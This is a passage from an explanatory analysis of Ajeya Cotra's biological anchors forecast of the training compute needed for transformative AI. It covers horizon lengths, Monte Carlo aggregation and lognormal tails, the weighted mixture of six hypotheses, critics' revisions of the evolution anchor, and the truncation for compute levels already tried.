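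10¹¹ × 3600 × 6.5 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Her printed calculation lists the parameter count as 10¹¹, but her total matches 3 × 10⁹. At her price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the run would cost $200 million, and she is not surprised that nobody had paid for it by 2020.

### The size of the model

For a transformative model, Cotra centres F on 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. This is ten times her central figure for the brain, because she thinks the network designs of 2020 were somewhat less efficient than the brain.

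Cotra derives P, the number of parameters, from F, the FLOP per second at which the model runs. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. She estimates that a transformative model would have to process inputs between 0.1 and 10 times a second, based on how often synapses fire, how many words people speak or read in a second, and how fast they react. Each parameter would then account for 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per second, so a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She expects researchers to aim for the lower half of that range because models with fewer parameters need less data. For simplicity, she gives P the same distribution as F, shifted down by 1.5 orders of magnitude. Its centre is 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a human brain.

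The exponent α determines how fast the need for data grows with the size of the network. A network ten times larger needs ten times as many data points if α is 1, and about six times as many if α is 0.8, Cotra's central value. Theoretical results tend to support a value of 1, while measurements on existing networks had given values from about 0.4 to 1.4.

### The effective horizon length

The effective horizon length is roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. When a model is trained to predict the next word, each guess can be checked immediately, so the horizon may be as short as a second. When a model is trained to run a company, it might take years for the results to show whether a decision was good. All else being equal, training with a horizon of one year takes 30 million times as much compute as training with a horizon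 of one second.

Cotra calls the horizon length H her biggest source of uncertainty and finds every value from one second to several years plausible. Her argument for a long horizon starts from the fact that neural networks learn slowly. AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft, while professional players train for a few years. GPT-3 read the equivalent of about 3,000 years of text and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that depends on language. To transform the economy, a model would have to learn new jobs or new sciences about as efficiently as people do. Cotra doubts that researchers can write such an efficient learning procedure by hand, so it would have to emerge from training, which is called meta-learning. Natural selection produced the human version by comparing animals over whole generations. Testing which of two models learns better might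 therefore take months or years of experience for each data point.

Developers can also shorten the horizon. A human supervisor can reward a sensible step immediately, as parents do when a child brushes its teeth. Developers might also train a model on short pieces of reasoning and let it combine them into long decisions. OpenAI trained its Dota system with a horizon of about two minutes, but the system won matches that last about 20 minutes because its skill in fast combat made up for its mediocre strategy.

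Most useful tasks mix short and long skills, so the effective horizon H must be an average over them. If 1% of the data points must each last a year, H is at least 1% of a year, or nearly four days, however short the others are. Cotra also considers a rule in which a share q of the data goes to the shortest skills, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on up to skills that take 32 years. She leaves q open, and lowering it from 0.8 to 0.2 raises H from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, which increases the estimate of required compute by five orders of magnitude.

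### The medians

Cotra divides the possible horizons into three bands, which she calls somewhat arbitrary, and uses a log-uniform distribution for each. She later weights the bands when she combines six hypotheses.

| Horizon | Range of H | Median H | Cotra's median for training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ FLOP |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
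| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ FLOP |

Only H differs between the rows, and its median rises by three orders of magnitude each time, so the median compute should too. Cotra's compute medians rise by 3.5 orders of magnitude each time, while Epoch AI's figures for the same three bands, 10³², 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁷, rise by 2.5. This is likely due to rounding, since medians of 3 × 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 3 × 10³⁷ would be consistent with both versions.

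These rounded figures imply 10³⁰ FLOP for each second of horizon. Dividing by F gives 10¹⁴ data points, or about one for every three parameters. Using the value of K from the video-game example would give six times as many data points and raise every median by 0.8 orders of magnitude. This discrepancy is small, since H alone ranges over eight or nine orders of magnitude.

### Drawing the factors at random

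The product of several distributions is another distribution, and there is often no simple formula for it. Monte Carlo simulation approximates it by repeated random draws. In each round, a program picks a random value for F, choosing likely values more often than unlikely ones, does the same for the other factors, and records the product. After 10,000 rounds, the fraction of products below 10³⁰ estimates the probability that 10³⁰ FLOP would be enough. If the true probability is 20%, the estimate will usually be within one percentage point of it. More rounds would reduce this sampling error, but they cannot correct a badly chosen range for H. Davidson later used the technique with a simulation of a whole economy.

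The shape of the result is easier to understand in logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors:

log(training FLOP) = log F + log H + log K + α × log P.

As an invented example, suppose four independent factors are each equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 10. Their product can range from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁴. Of the 81 equally likely combinations, only one gives the lowest value and one the highest, while 19 give exactly 1, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

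The central limit theorem extends this to other distributions. The sum of many independent quantities approaches a bell curve if each has a finite variance and no single one dominates. When the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve, the quantity itself has a lognormal distribution. A product of many independent factors therefore tends towards a lognormal, even if the factors are not lognormal themselves.

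The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of independent quantities add. In the example, one factor has a standard deviation of 0.8 orders of magnitude. Four such factors together have four times the variance, so their combined standard deviation is double, or 1.6 orders of magnitude.

### When factors move together

The rule that variances add holds only for quantities that are uncorrelated, and F and P in Cotra's formula are closely related. A simulation could treat them in two ways. If it draws F and then divides by 30 to get P, log P equals log F − 1.5, and the formula becomes

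log(training FLOP) = 1.8 × log F + log H + log K − 1.2, when α = 0.8.

An error of one order of magnitude in F then becomes an error of 1.8 orders of magnitude in the total. If the simulation draws F and P separately, their errors sometimes cancel, so a standard deviation of one order of magnitude in each produces a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.8²), or about 1.3, in the total.

Cotra's description fits the first method. She explains, while discussing the human-lifetime anchor, that F affects the neural-network totals twice, since a model that does more computation also has more parameters and needs more data. She estimates that raising F by one order of magnitude raises training compute by about two. Separate draws would also produce some very odd networks. One might perform 10¹⁸ FLOP per second with 10¹² parameters, which is a million FLOP per parameter per second and a thousand times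 the top of her range.

To see how much the horizon adds, suppose it is equally likely to lie in any order of magnitude from one second to 10⁸ seconds, or about three years. An even spread over a width w has a standard deviation of w/√12, so eight orders of magnitude give 2.3. If F has a standard deviation of 1 and determines P, the total is

√(1.8² + 2.3²) ≈ 2.9 orders of magnitude.

The next table adds separate draws and a standard deviation of 2 for F. This larger value is closer to Cotra's view, because she allowed for a transformative model to differ in size from the brain by about three orders of magnitude in either direction. The median is 10³⁴ FLOP throughout, and K and α stay fixed. The last column assumes a bell curve for log F.

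| Standard deviation of F | How F and P vary | Standard deviation of the total | Probability that 10³⁰ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | separately | 2.6 | 6% |
| 1 | together | 2.9 | 9% |
| 2 | separately | 3.4 | 13% |
| 2 | together | 4.3 | 18% |

The correlation makes little difference when F has the smaller spread, because the horizon then accounts for most of the variance, but it adds almost an order of magnitude to the standard deviation when F has the larger spread. The probability that 10³⁰ FLOP would be enough is three times as high in the last row as in the first.

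### Why the mean is uninformative

A lognormal distribution is symmetrical in orders of magnitude but extremely lopsided in FLOP. A total ten orders of magnitude above the median adds far more to the average than a total ten orders below it takes away. If the standard deviation is σ orders of magnitude, then

mean / median = 10^(1.15 × σ²).

With σ = 1, the mean is 14 times the median. With σ = 2.9, it is nearly ten orders of magnitude higher than the median, so a median of 10³⁴ FLOP implies a mean of almost 10⁴⁴ FLOP. That mean is hundreds of times Cotra's estimate of the compute used by all of evolution, even though the probability that training would take more compute than evolution is only about 1% under the same distribution.

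The mean also depends on details of the distribution's shape that hardly affect anything else. An even spread for H has an upper limit, so the product in the example is not exactly lognormal. Its mean is 6.5 orders of magnitude above the median, compared with nearly ten for the lognormal. Both distributions have their 5th and 95th percentiles about 4.8 orders of magnitude from the median, but their means differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

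Simulation does not help much in estimating the mean. Half of the lognormal mean comes from totals above 5 × 10⁵³ FLOP, which fewer than one draw in a hundred billion would reach. A simulation with a million draws would almost certainly include none of these totals and give a mean that was far too low. Its median and percentiles would be accurate, and forecasting dates requires only those.

### The same argument about alien civilisations

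In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) applied this reasoning to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy. It multiplies seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to the average lifetime of a civilisation. Most published estimates use a single best guess for each factor, and 64% of them exceed 100 civilisations. Such high estimates make our failure to find even one seem paradoxical. Sandberg and his co-authors argue that the paradox comes from treating the guesses as certain.

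"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" starts with an invented example in which nine factors are multiplied to give the chance of a civilisation arising at a star. Each factor is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 civilisations. The probability that it has none is then about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When the factors are drawn at random instead, 21% of the simulated galaxies are empty. The average number of civilisations is still 100, because the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means. But the median is only about nine, and a few very small factors are enough to leave a galaxy with no civilisations.

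Using ranges based on the state of scientific knowledge, Sandberg and colleagues get a mean of 27 million civilisations, a median of 0.32, and a 52% probability that the expected number is below one. Forgan (2008), in *A Numerical Testbed for Hypotheses of Extraterrestrial Life and Intelligence*, had already replaced average values with random draws in a Monte Carlo simulation. Sandberg and colleagues added much wider ranges, especially for the origin of life, and applied the result to the Fermi paradox.

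Their model also shows where the central limit theorem stops being useful. They represent the rate at which life begins with a lognormal whose standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude. The fraction of planets with life cannot exceed 1, so high rates all give fractions close to 1, while low rates give a very long tail of tiny fractions. Seven factors are too few to smooth this out, and the result looks more like two bell curves than one. Even with every other factor set to its most optimistic published value, the expected number of civilisations has a 41% probability of being below one. In the example based on Cotra's formula, the horizon H contributes about three fifths of the variance when F has a standard deviation of 1, so combining her factors does little to average out a mistake about H.

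More uncertainty about the origin of life makes an empty galaxy more plausible, so Sandberg and colleagues can be cautious by choosing narrower ranges, which weaken their own case. A forecaster of AI has no equivalent cautious choice, because wider ranges make both very low and very high compute requirements more likely. In the table above, raising the standard deviation of F from 1 to 2 while P moves with it doubles the probability that 10³⁰ FLOP would be enough, from 9% to 18%, and also doubles the probability that 10³⁸ FLOP would be too little.

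### Where the ranges come from

Somebody has to choose the ranges that a simulation uses. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough for the brain's computation, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is necessary. He added that he is not a neuroscientist and that neuroscientists have no consensus. If the median is 10¹⁵, his conclusions are compatible with a bell curve of any standard deviation up to 4.7 orders of magnitude. Whether the standard deviation is 1 or 4 matters a great deal in a formula that multiplies an error in F by 1.8.

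Forecasters can check one person's judgement against the spread of published estimates. Sandberg and colleagues also drew each factor of the Drake equation at random from the values in earlier papers. The totals in those papers ranged over 11 orders of magnitude, but recombining their factors produced a pessimistic tail more than 30 orders of magnitude long. This method gave a 30% probability that the expected number of civilizations in the galaxy was below one, compared with 52% from Sandberg and colleagues' own ranges. Both methods made an empty galaxy plausible, which supports the main conclusion more than it supports either exact percentage.

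David Schneider-Joseph raises a different problem with the centre of F in a comment quoted in *Open Thread 422*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Cotra judged how far 2020 algorithms fell short of the brain by comparing other human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph points out that most of these comparisons have little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later.

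This is a serious objection, because Cotra's forecast also reduces the requirement as algorithms improve after 2020. If somebody had made the same comparisons in 2000 and assumed, as she does, that algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years, their requirement would have fallen by two to three orders of magnitude by 2020. It would then have been that much lower than the same estimate made in 2020. Cotra did use some evidence that depends on the date, including how the abilities of recent AI models compared with those of bees. But nobody can tell from the comparisons involving kidneys and solar panels which year's algorithms the estimate applies to.

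### Other dependencies between the factors

The constants K and α should also vary together. A scaling law has to fit the networks researchers have already trained, so a higher α requires a lower K. Cotra makes the related observation that uncertainty about α matters less for networks with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, because they are close in size to existing networks. For example, suppose the law has to give the right amount of data for a network of 10¹⁰ parameters. Raising α by 0.2 then increases the data for 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters by 0.9 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.9 if K stayed fixed. Ignoring the connection between K and α therefore makes the distribution too wide, whereas ignoring the one between F and P makes it too narrow.

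The number of data points still depends heavily on the exponent. In the discussion of *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a commenter estimated that an exponent of 0.3 would reduce the number to about 10⁷, while 1.6 would raise it to about 10²⁴. The post's author found the evidence noisy but still gave more than a 50% probability to an exponent of 1, partly on theoretical grounds.

The relation between H and the size of the model is less clear. It might be positive, since Cotra suspects that a network much smaller than a mouse's brain could not learn to learn complex behaviour, and such learning is her main reason for expecting a long horizon. It might be negative, because developers who faced a very long horizon would have a strong reason to look for a design with fewer parameters. In the example, the standard deviation falls from 2.9 to 2.1 orders of magnitude if the correlation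 between log H and the part of the total that depends on F is −0.5, and rises to 3.6 if it is +0.5. Sandberg and colleagues face the same difficulty, since events such as gamma-ray bursts could affect many planets at once. They treat their factors as uncorrelated in the main calculation and find that correlation has only a modest effect in the two cases they test.

### How finely to divide the problem

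The total spread can also depend on how many factors the forecaster writes down. If a forecaster always gives each uncertain factor a standard deviation of one order of magnitude and treats the factors as independent, the total has a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude with four factors and three with nine. The forecaster could go from four factors to nine without learning anything, by splitting the brain's computation into synapses, firing rates and FLOP per firing, and then splitting those again.

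A consistent forecaster would narrow the range for each factor as the number of factors grew. If a quantity has a standard deviation of 1 and the forecaster splits it into four independent, equally uncertain factors, each should have a standard deviation of 0.5. Splitting a quantity helps when the factors are easier to estimate than the whole, and the range for the whole should then become narrower. For example, people can count synapses more reliably than they can guess how much computation a brain does. Comparing the product with a direct judgement about the whole can reveal spread that comes only from how the forecaster split it.

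Cotra told a reader of her draft that she found it easier to think about the final spread in training compute. She aimed for roughly five orders of magnitude on either side, in addition to the uncertainty in the anchor itself, and then divided this spread between model size and the scaling law, giving more to whichever seemed more uncertain. She acknowledged that the division was fairly arbitrary. This approach keeps her estimate from widening with every added factor, but it also means that the width of her distribution is partly a judgement she made before multiplying the factors.

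## Ajeya Cotra's weighted combination of six hypotheses

The medians of Cotra's three horizon bands run from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, and she found no decisive reason to choose one band over the others. She kept each as a separate hypothesis about required compute and added three more, based on a human lifetime, the human genome and the evolution of the brain. She weighted each hypothesis by her probability that it was correct and combined all six into one distribution for the compute required using 2020 algorithms.

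| Hypothesis | Median required compute | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% | 35% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% | 65% |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% | 90% |
| None of the six | higher | 10% | 100% |

The lifetime median was 10²⁷ FLOP before Cotra allowed for the training runs that developers had already tried.

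### What each hypothesis requires

Under the lifetime hypothesis, training a model takes about as much computation as a brain performs while a child grows up, multiplied by 1,000 to correct for the crudeness of 2020 methods. Cotra chose this factor somewhat arbitrarily. She thought it had to be large because neural networks need much more data than people do, and because babies may start with knowledge that evolution gave them, such as a rough grasp of faces and solid objects. Cotra saw two ways the hypothesis could be true. A model with a thousandth of the brain's computing speed might be enough if it could learn from data points lasting a few seconds, or researchers might get a very large model to learn about as efficiently as a baby.

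The three neural-network hypotheses use the same training formula and differ only in horizon length. Under the short-horizon hypothesis, a model can learn nearly everything it needs by predicting what comes next, and long-term skills take little extra training. Cotra thought short-horizon training could probably automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of people's economically valuable work, including customer service calls and some routine programming. Under the medium-horizon hypothesis, training a model to do transformative work requires data points that each span hours or days. Under the long-horizon hypothesis, developers find no way to avoid data points that span months or years.

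The genome hypothesis uses horizons of one to 32 years but far fewer parameters. Evolution searched through genomes rather than all possible brains, and a human genome holds only about 750 million bytes. Cotra therefore centres her estimate of the number of parameters on 750 million, compared with 3 × 10¹⁴ in the neural-network hypotheses. Her median of 3 × 10³³ FLOP corresponds to a little over two data points per parameter, each lasting about five years.

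Taken literally, this means researchers would have to design a network that performs over ten million FLOP per second with each parameter. Cotra doubts they could do so quickly, since such a design would have saved so much computation that somebody would probably have used it already. She finds it more plausible that an ordinary large network needs only about as many long data points as the genome has bytes, and can learn the rest from short ones. But she sees evidence against both versions, because nobody had yet trained a small model to pick up new video games. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so by the same reasoning this training should have cost under $3 million, rather than the $200 million her neural-network formula gives.

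The evolution hypothesis assumes that human designers do very little better than natural selection did starting from a crude net of a few dozen nerve cells. A developer might use 10⁴¹ FLOP by training a model 100 times larger than the neural-network hypotheses call for, or by using much more data. Cotra set the median at her estimate of evolution's total compute, even though she thought engineers could improve on evolution. Lowering the median by several orders of magnitude would have put it below the long-horizon median, which seemed odd for a hypothesis about less efficient methods.

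### How Cotra chose the weights

Cotra began at the expensive end. She put 90% on the evolution hypothesis or a cheaper one being right, and 80% on the long-horizon hypothesis or a cheaper one. She regards the long-horizon hypothesis as a cautious default, because it makes standard or conservative assumptions about model size, data and horizon length. Her reasons for the individual weights are:

- Lifetime, 5%: machine-learning systems consistently need many more examples than people do, and companies could already have paid for many of the training runs that would suffice under this hypothesis.
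- Short horizon, 20%: several researchers told her that learning to predict what happens next could plausibly account for most of the cost of training.
- Genome, 10%: the genome is a somewhat plausible guide to how much long-horizon data a model needs, though not clearly better than other guides.
- Medium horizon, 30%: if learning to learn naturally takes months per data point, human feedback and similar techniques could plausibly shorten that by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Reaching the short range would take a factor of 100,000 to a million.
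- Long horizon, 15%: this is what remains of the 80% after the four cheaper hypotheses.
- Evolution, 10%: this is the difference between 90% and 80%.

The two hypotheses that require the most compute therefore get the weight left over from the others. Cotra says the division depends on "intuitive priors that may differ from person to person". Her arguments support ranking medium horizons as likelier than short ones, and short ones as likelier than a human lifetime, but they would fit a weight of 25% or 40% on the medium horizon about as well as 30%. She also expected researchers to get better at shortening horizons by 2030 or 2040, and thought a more accurate model would shift weight towards the short end over time.

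### Mixtures and the alternatives

Cotra combines the hypotheses as a mixture, which is a weighted average of their probabilities. If x is the logarithm of required compute and fᵢ is the density under hypothesis i, which has weight wᵢ, the combined density is

f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + w₆f₆(x).

The same rule applies to cumulative probabilities. If 10³⁰ FLOP has a 40% chance of being enough under the short-horizon hypothesis, and that hypothesis has a weight of 20%, it contributes eight percentage points to the total. A simulation gets the same result by picking a hypothesis at random according to the weights, drawing a value from that hypothesis alone, and repeating both steps.

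A forecaster could instead average the logarithms of the estimates, so that 10²⁸ and 10³⁶ become 10³². With whole distributions, this means averaging the medians, then the 10th percentiles, and so on. A forecaster could also multiply the densities and rescale the product to sum to one.

Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight and bell curves with medians of 10²⁸ and 10³⁶ FLOP, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude. The three rules then give:

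| | Mixture | Averaging logarithms | Multiplying densities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10³² FLOP | 10³² FLOP | 10³² FLOP |
| Probability of a requirement between 10³¹ and 10³³ | 2% | 50% | 65% |
| Probability that 10³⁰ FLOP is enough | 45% | 9% | 3% |

The mixture keeps both peaks, with almost no probability between them. The other rules produce a single peak around 10³², a value that is unlikely under either hypothesis. The median of the mixture is also 10³², so a forecaster who published only the median would be reporting one of the least likely values in the range.

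A mixture suits Cotra's hypotheses better than averaging the estimates or multiplying the curves, because the hypotheses are rival accounts of what training involves. Averaging works for noisy measurements of the same thing, such as two surveyors' figures for the height of a hill, and multiplying works when each curve represents separate evidence and all of it is sound. The drawback of a mixture is that disagreement between the hypotheses never narrows the result. Its variance is the average variance within the hypotheses plus the variance between their means, and an unlikely hypothesis keeps its share of the probability however far it lies from the others.

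### The combined curve

Cotra's six curves are much wider than the two in the example. They also differ in shape, with a long upper tail for the lifetime hypothesis and a long lower tail for evolution. A rough reconstruction can give all six a bell curve with a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude, close to the 4.3 in the earlier example where model size and parameters varied together. With her medians and weights, the mixture is:

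| Required compute | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 10²⁸ FLOP | 10% |
| 10²⁸ to 10³² | 19% |
| 10³² to 10³⁶ | 26% |
| 10³⁶ to 10⁴⁰ | 21% |
| 10⁴⁰ to 10⁴⁴ | 10% |
| Above 10⁴⁴ | 4% |
| None of the six hypotheses | 10% |

The six hypotheses merge into a single low peak when combined. Two bell curves of equal height and width produce two peaks only if their medians are more than two standard deviations apart, which here means eight orders of magnitude, and the medians of neighbouring hypotheses are at most 3.5 orders of magnitude apart. Each order of magnitude from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ gets between 3% and 7% of the probability, similar to the 4% in Davidson's log-uniform model. If one of the six hypotheses is right, there is a 90% chance that the requirement lies between about 10²⁶ and 3 × 10⁴³ FLOP, a range of more than 17 orders of magnitude.

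The median in that case is about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, the same as for the medium-horizon hypothesis alone. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes this to the highest and lowest anchors canceling out, and leaves open whether the method worked as intended or was lucky.

In Cotra's table, the running total of 80% is the probability she gives to the long-horizon hypothesis and those that require less compute. The chance that the long-horizon median of 10³⁸ FLOP would be enough is lower, because half of the long-horizon curve and the upper tails of those other hypotheses lie above it. In the reconstruction, that chance is 67%, and it reaches 80% only at 10⁴¹ FLOP.

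The overlap also makes the weights hard to test. If researchers learned that the requirement was 10³³ FLOP, the probability of the medium-horizon hypothesis, given that one of the six is right, would rise only from 33% to 42%, and the short-horizon and genome hypotheses would remain quite plausible. Cotra counts a hypothesis as correct if the compute falls well within its distribution, whatever the training run looks like, but a run of that size would support several hypotheses at once.

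### Different weights

Cotra could see how someone might give a combined probability of a third, instead of 80%, to the long-horizon hypothesis and those that require less compute. If those five hypotheses keep their relative weights and evolution keeps its 10%, the probability that 10³⁴ FLOP is enough drops from 42% to 18% in the reconstruction.

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, put more weight on lower compute estimates. He thought the conversion from bytes in a genome to parameters in a network was implausible and reduced that hypothesis's weight to 1%. He also gave the evolution hypothesis less weight, because gradient descent, the standard method of training networks, is much more efficient than evolutionary search and AI systems can start from human knowledge. The last row below applies his weights to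 the bell curves above.

| Hypothesis | Cotra | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 24% | 40% |
| Genome | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 35% | 20% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 17% | 10% |
| Evolution | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| Probability that 10³⁰ FLOP is enough | 18% | 22% | 30% |

Hobbhahn's median dates for when the compute becomes affordable are 2036 and 2032, compared with about 2052 for Cotra. His weights explain only a small part of the difference, because on their own they lower the centre of the distribution by roughly one and two orders of magnitude, or two to five years at the pace Cotra assumes. The rest comes mainly from his assumptions that algorithms improve faster and that a transformative model could do less computation than the brain.

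### Whether the hypotheses are independent

All six hypotheses depend on estimates of how much computation nervous systems perform, so they are not six separate pieces of evidence. The three neural-network hypotheses and the genome hypothesis use the same distribution for F, the model's computation per subjective second, which Cotra bases on her figure for the brain. The lifetime hypothesis uses the brain figure directly. Her evolution estimate depends on a similar conversion, since she assumes 10⁴ FLOP/s for a nematode, which has about 7,500 synapses. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt observe that the brain figure affects every anchor, and that the estimates Carlsmith reviewed range from 10¹² to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

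If synapses do 100 times as much computation as Cotra assumes, the lifetime, genome and evolution medians rise by about two orders of magnitude. The neural-network medians rise by 3.6 orders of magnitude, because the estimate of the brain's computation also sets the number of parameters. The weighted distribution moves up by about three orders of magnitude, which makes the forecast date eight years later. Using six hypotheses doesn't protect against this error, because it shifts them all in the same direction.

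Using a mixture at least avoids treating agreement among the hypotheses as confirmation. The genome and medium-horizon medians are only a factor of ten apart, but the mixture gives the region around them no more probability than the weighted average of the hypotheses does. Multiplying the densities would concentrate probability there, and would count the same estimate of F four times.

The number of hypotheses depends partly on how Cotra chose to divide them. Equal weights would put half the probability on the three neural-network horizon bands, but only a quarter if they were a single hypothesis. Cotra avoids this dependence by judging each weight separately, and gives the three bands 65% in total.

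### Revisions of the evolution anchor

Critics have disputed the evolution anchor more than most of the other anchors, partly because people use it as an upper limit. Ahuja and Schmidt collected the objections and estimated how far each would move the total. The last column below uses the same bell curves as before, with only the evolution median changed.

| Basis for the estimate | Computation in evolution | Probability that 10³⁸ FLOP is enough |
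|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt's best guess from the brain's use of energy | 9 × 10³⁷ FLOP | 70% |
| Cotra's count of nerve cells | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 67% |
| Ege Erdil's calculation from the Earth's energy | 10⁴⁵ FLOP | 65% |
| Cotra's count with the largest correction for luck | 10⁴⁷ FLOP | 65% |
| A simulation of every atom | 10⁶⁰ FLOP | 65% |

Several critics object that Cotra counts only what nerve cells do, whereas a rerun of evolution would also have to simulate the animals' environment. Nuño Sempere suggested the video game Minecraft and simulations of the atmosphere as possible standards for how detailed that environment should be. Ahuja and Schmidt estimate that running either for a billion years would add between 5 × 10²⁷ and about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is negligible next to 10⁴¹. But this covers only one copy of the game. If each of Cotra's 10²¹ worms needed surroundings as detailed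 as one game of Minecraft, at 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, simulating them for 10¹⁶ seconds would take 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out how much detail evolution needs and made little progress.

*Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* gives the largest figure. It proposes simulating molecules because natural selection acts on DNA. The calculation allows one FLOP per second for each atom, with 10²⁸ atoms in each of 10¹⁰ people, and multiplies by a million to include other organisms and the environment. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt think one FLOP per second is far too little for an atom, but also point out that the factor of a million is arbitrary and that many of the atoms had no bearing on intelligence.

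Erdil instead starts from the energy the Earth takes in, about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and at 3 kelvin the Earth's yearly energy would allow about 10⁴⁷ erasures. Erdil lowers this figure by roughly 11 orders of magnitude because a FLOP takes many erasures, real systems are far less efficient than the limit, most of the energy plays no part in evolution, and the Earth's surface is much warmer than 3 kelvin. That leaves 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. Cotra's own estimate is 10⁴¹, though *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives it as 10⁴⁵.

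Ahuja and Schmidt replace the physical limit with the efficiency of a human brain or body, arguing that the average joule reaching the Earth produced less computation than a joule in a person. Their upper bounds are 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the brain and 2 × 10⁴⁰ using the whole body, both slightly below Cotra's figure. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule, so the energy reaching the Earth over a billion years would give 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Getting down to 6 × 10⁴⁰ takes a further reduction of more than six orders of magnitude, presumably for energy that powered no computation. The bounds are less secure than they look because they depend on the size of that reduction.

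The correction for luck accounts for a selection effect. People can only observe a planet where intelligence evolved, so Earth's history is weak evidence of how often evolution succeeds. If success is rare, an engineer might have to rerun evolution many times. Erdil puts the correction at no more than six orders of magnitude, using a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which life has to pass several very unlikely steps. He also argues that it could be zero, because the last unlikely step in Hanson's model would have come around 300 million years ago, while Erdil thinks the abilities that matter for general intelligence appeared within the last ten million.

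None of these revisions changes the mixture much, because altering one hypothesis cannot change the probability at any level of compute by more than that hypothesis's weight. The evolution hypothesis has a weight of 10%, and most of its curve already lies above 10³⁸ FLOP. If the mixture were instead formed by averaging the logarithms of the estimates, replacing evolution's 10⁴¹ with 10⁶⁰ would raise the centre of the whole distribution by about two orders of magnitude.

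The revisions matter more to a forecaster who uses evolution as the upper end of the range, as Davidson does in his log-uniform model. Ahuja and Schmidt warn that the computation evolution performed differs from the computation people would need to imitate it. A total of 10⁶⁰ FLOP for every atom would be a safer upper limit than 10⁴¹, but spreading probability evenly up to it would give a lot of weight to amounts almost nobody thinks necessary.

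## Adjusting for compute levels that have already been tried

The lower end of the range also needs correcting, because it includes amounts of compute that developers have already used in training runs. Cotra's lifetime hypothesis originally had a median of 10²⁷ FLOP, with a lower tail extending well below the 10²³ FLOP used to train AlphaStar. If 10²² FLOP had been enough with 2020 methods, somebody would probably have trained a transformative model by then. Nobody had, which is evidence that the requirement is higher.

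The forecaster calculates the correction with Bayes' rule, as with the weights in Davidson's hyperprior, by multiplying each level's probability by the chance that TAI would still be absent if that level were enough, then rescaling the results to sum to one.

### Cotra's truncation

Cotra gives requirements below 10²³ FLOP no probability at all and leaves those above 10²⁷ alone. In between, the share she keeps rises in a straight line on the logarithmic scale. If x is the logarithm of required compute, she keeps

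(x − 23) / 4

of the original probability, which is a quarter at 10²⁴, half at 10²⁵ and three quarters at 10²⁶. She then rescales each hypothesis so that its curve again sums to one.

The sloping part covers untried training runs that someone could have paid for. AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train, and Cotra thinks companies would have spent far more if they had expected large profits. At her price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have cost $10 billion, so the absence of such a run is weak evidence about whether it would have worked.

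She calls this an "efficient markets" argument. If the lifetime hypothesis were right, AI companies would have been vastly underpriced in 2020. One affordable training run could have raised the yearly value added by machine learning from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions, and world economic growth from about 3% to 30%, with no stage in between. Cotra would have expected AI to be adding much more value already in that case, though she doesn't believe that markets are always efficient or that technology always advances smoothly.

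The truncation removed about 30% of the probability from the lifetime hypothesis, about 10% from the short-horizon hypothesis and less than 5% from each of the others. The result for the lifetime hypothesis is similar to truncating a bell curve centred on 10²⁷ FLOP with a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude, which loses 32% of its probability and has its median rise to about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, close to the 10²⁸ that Cotra reports after the adjustment.

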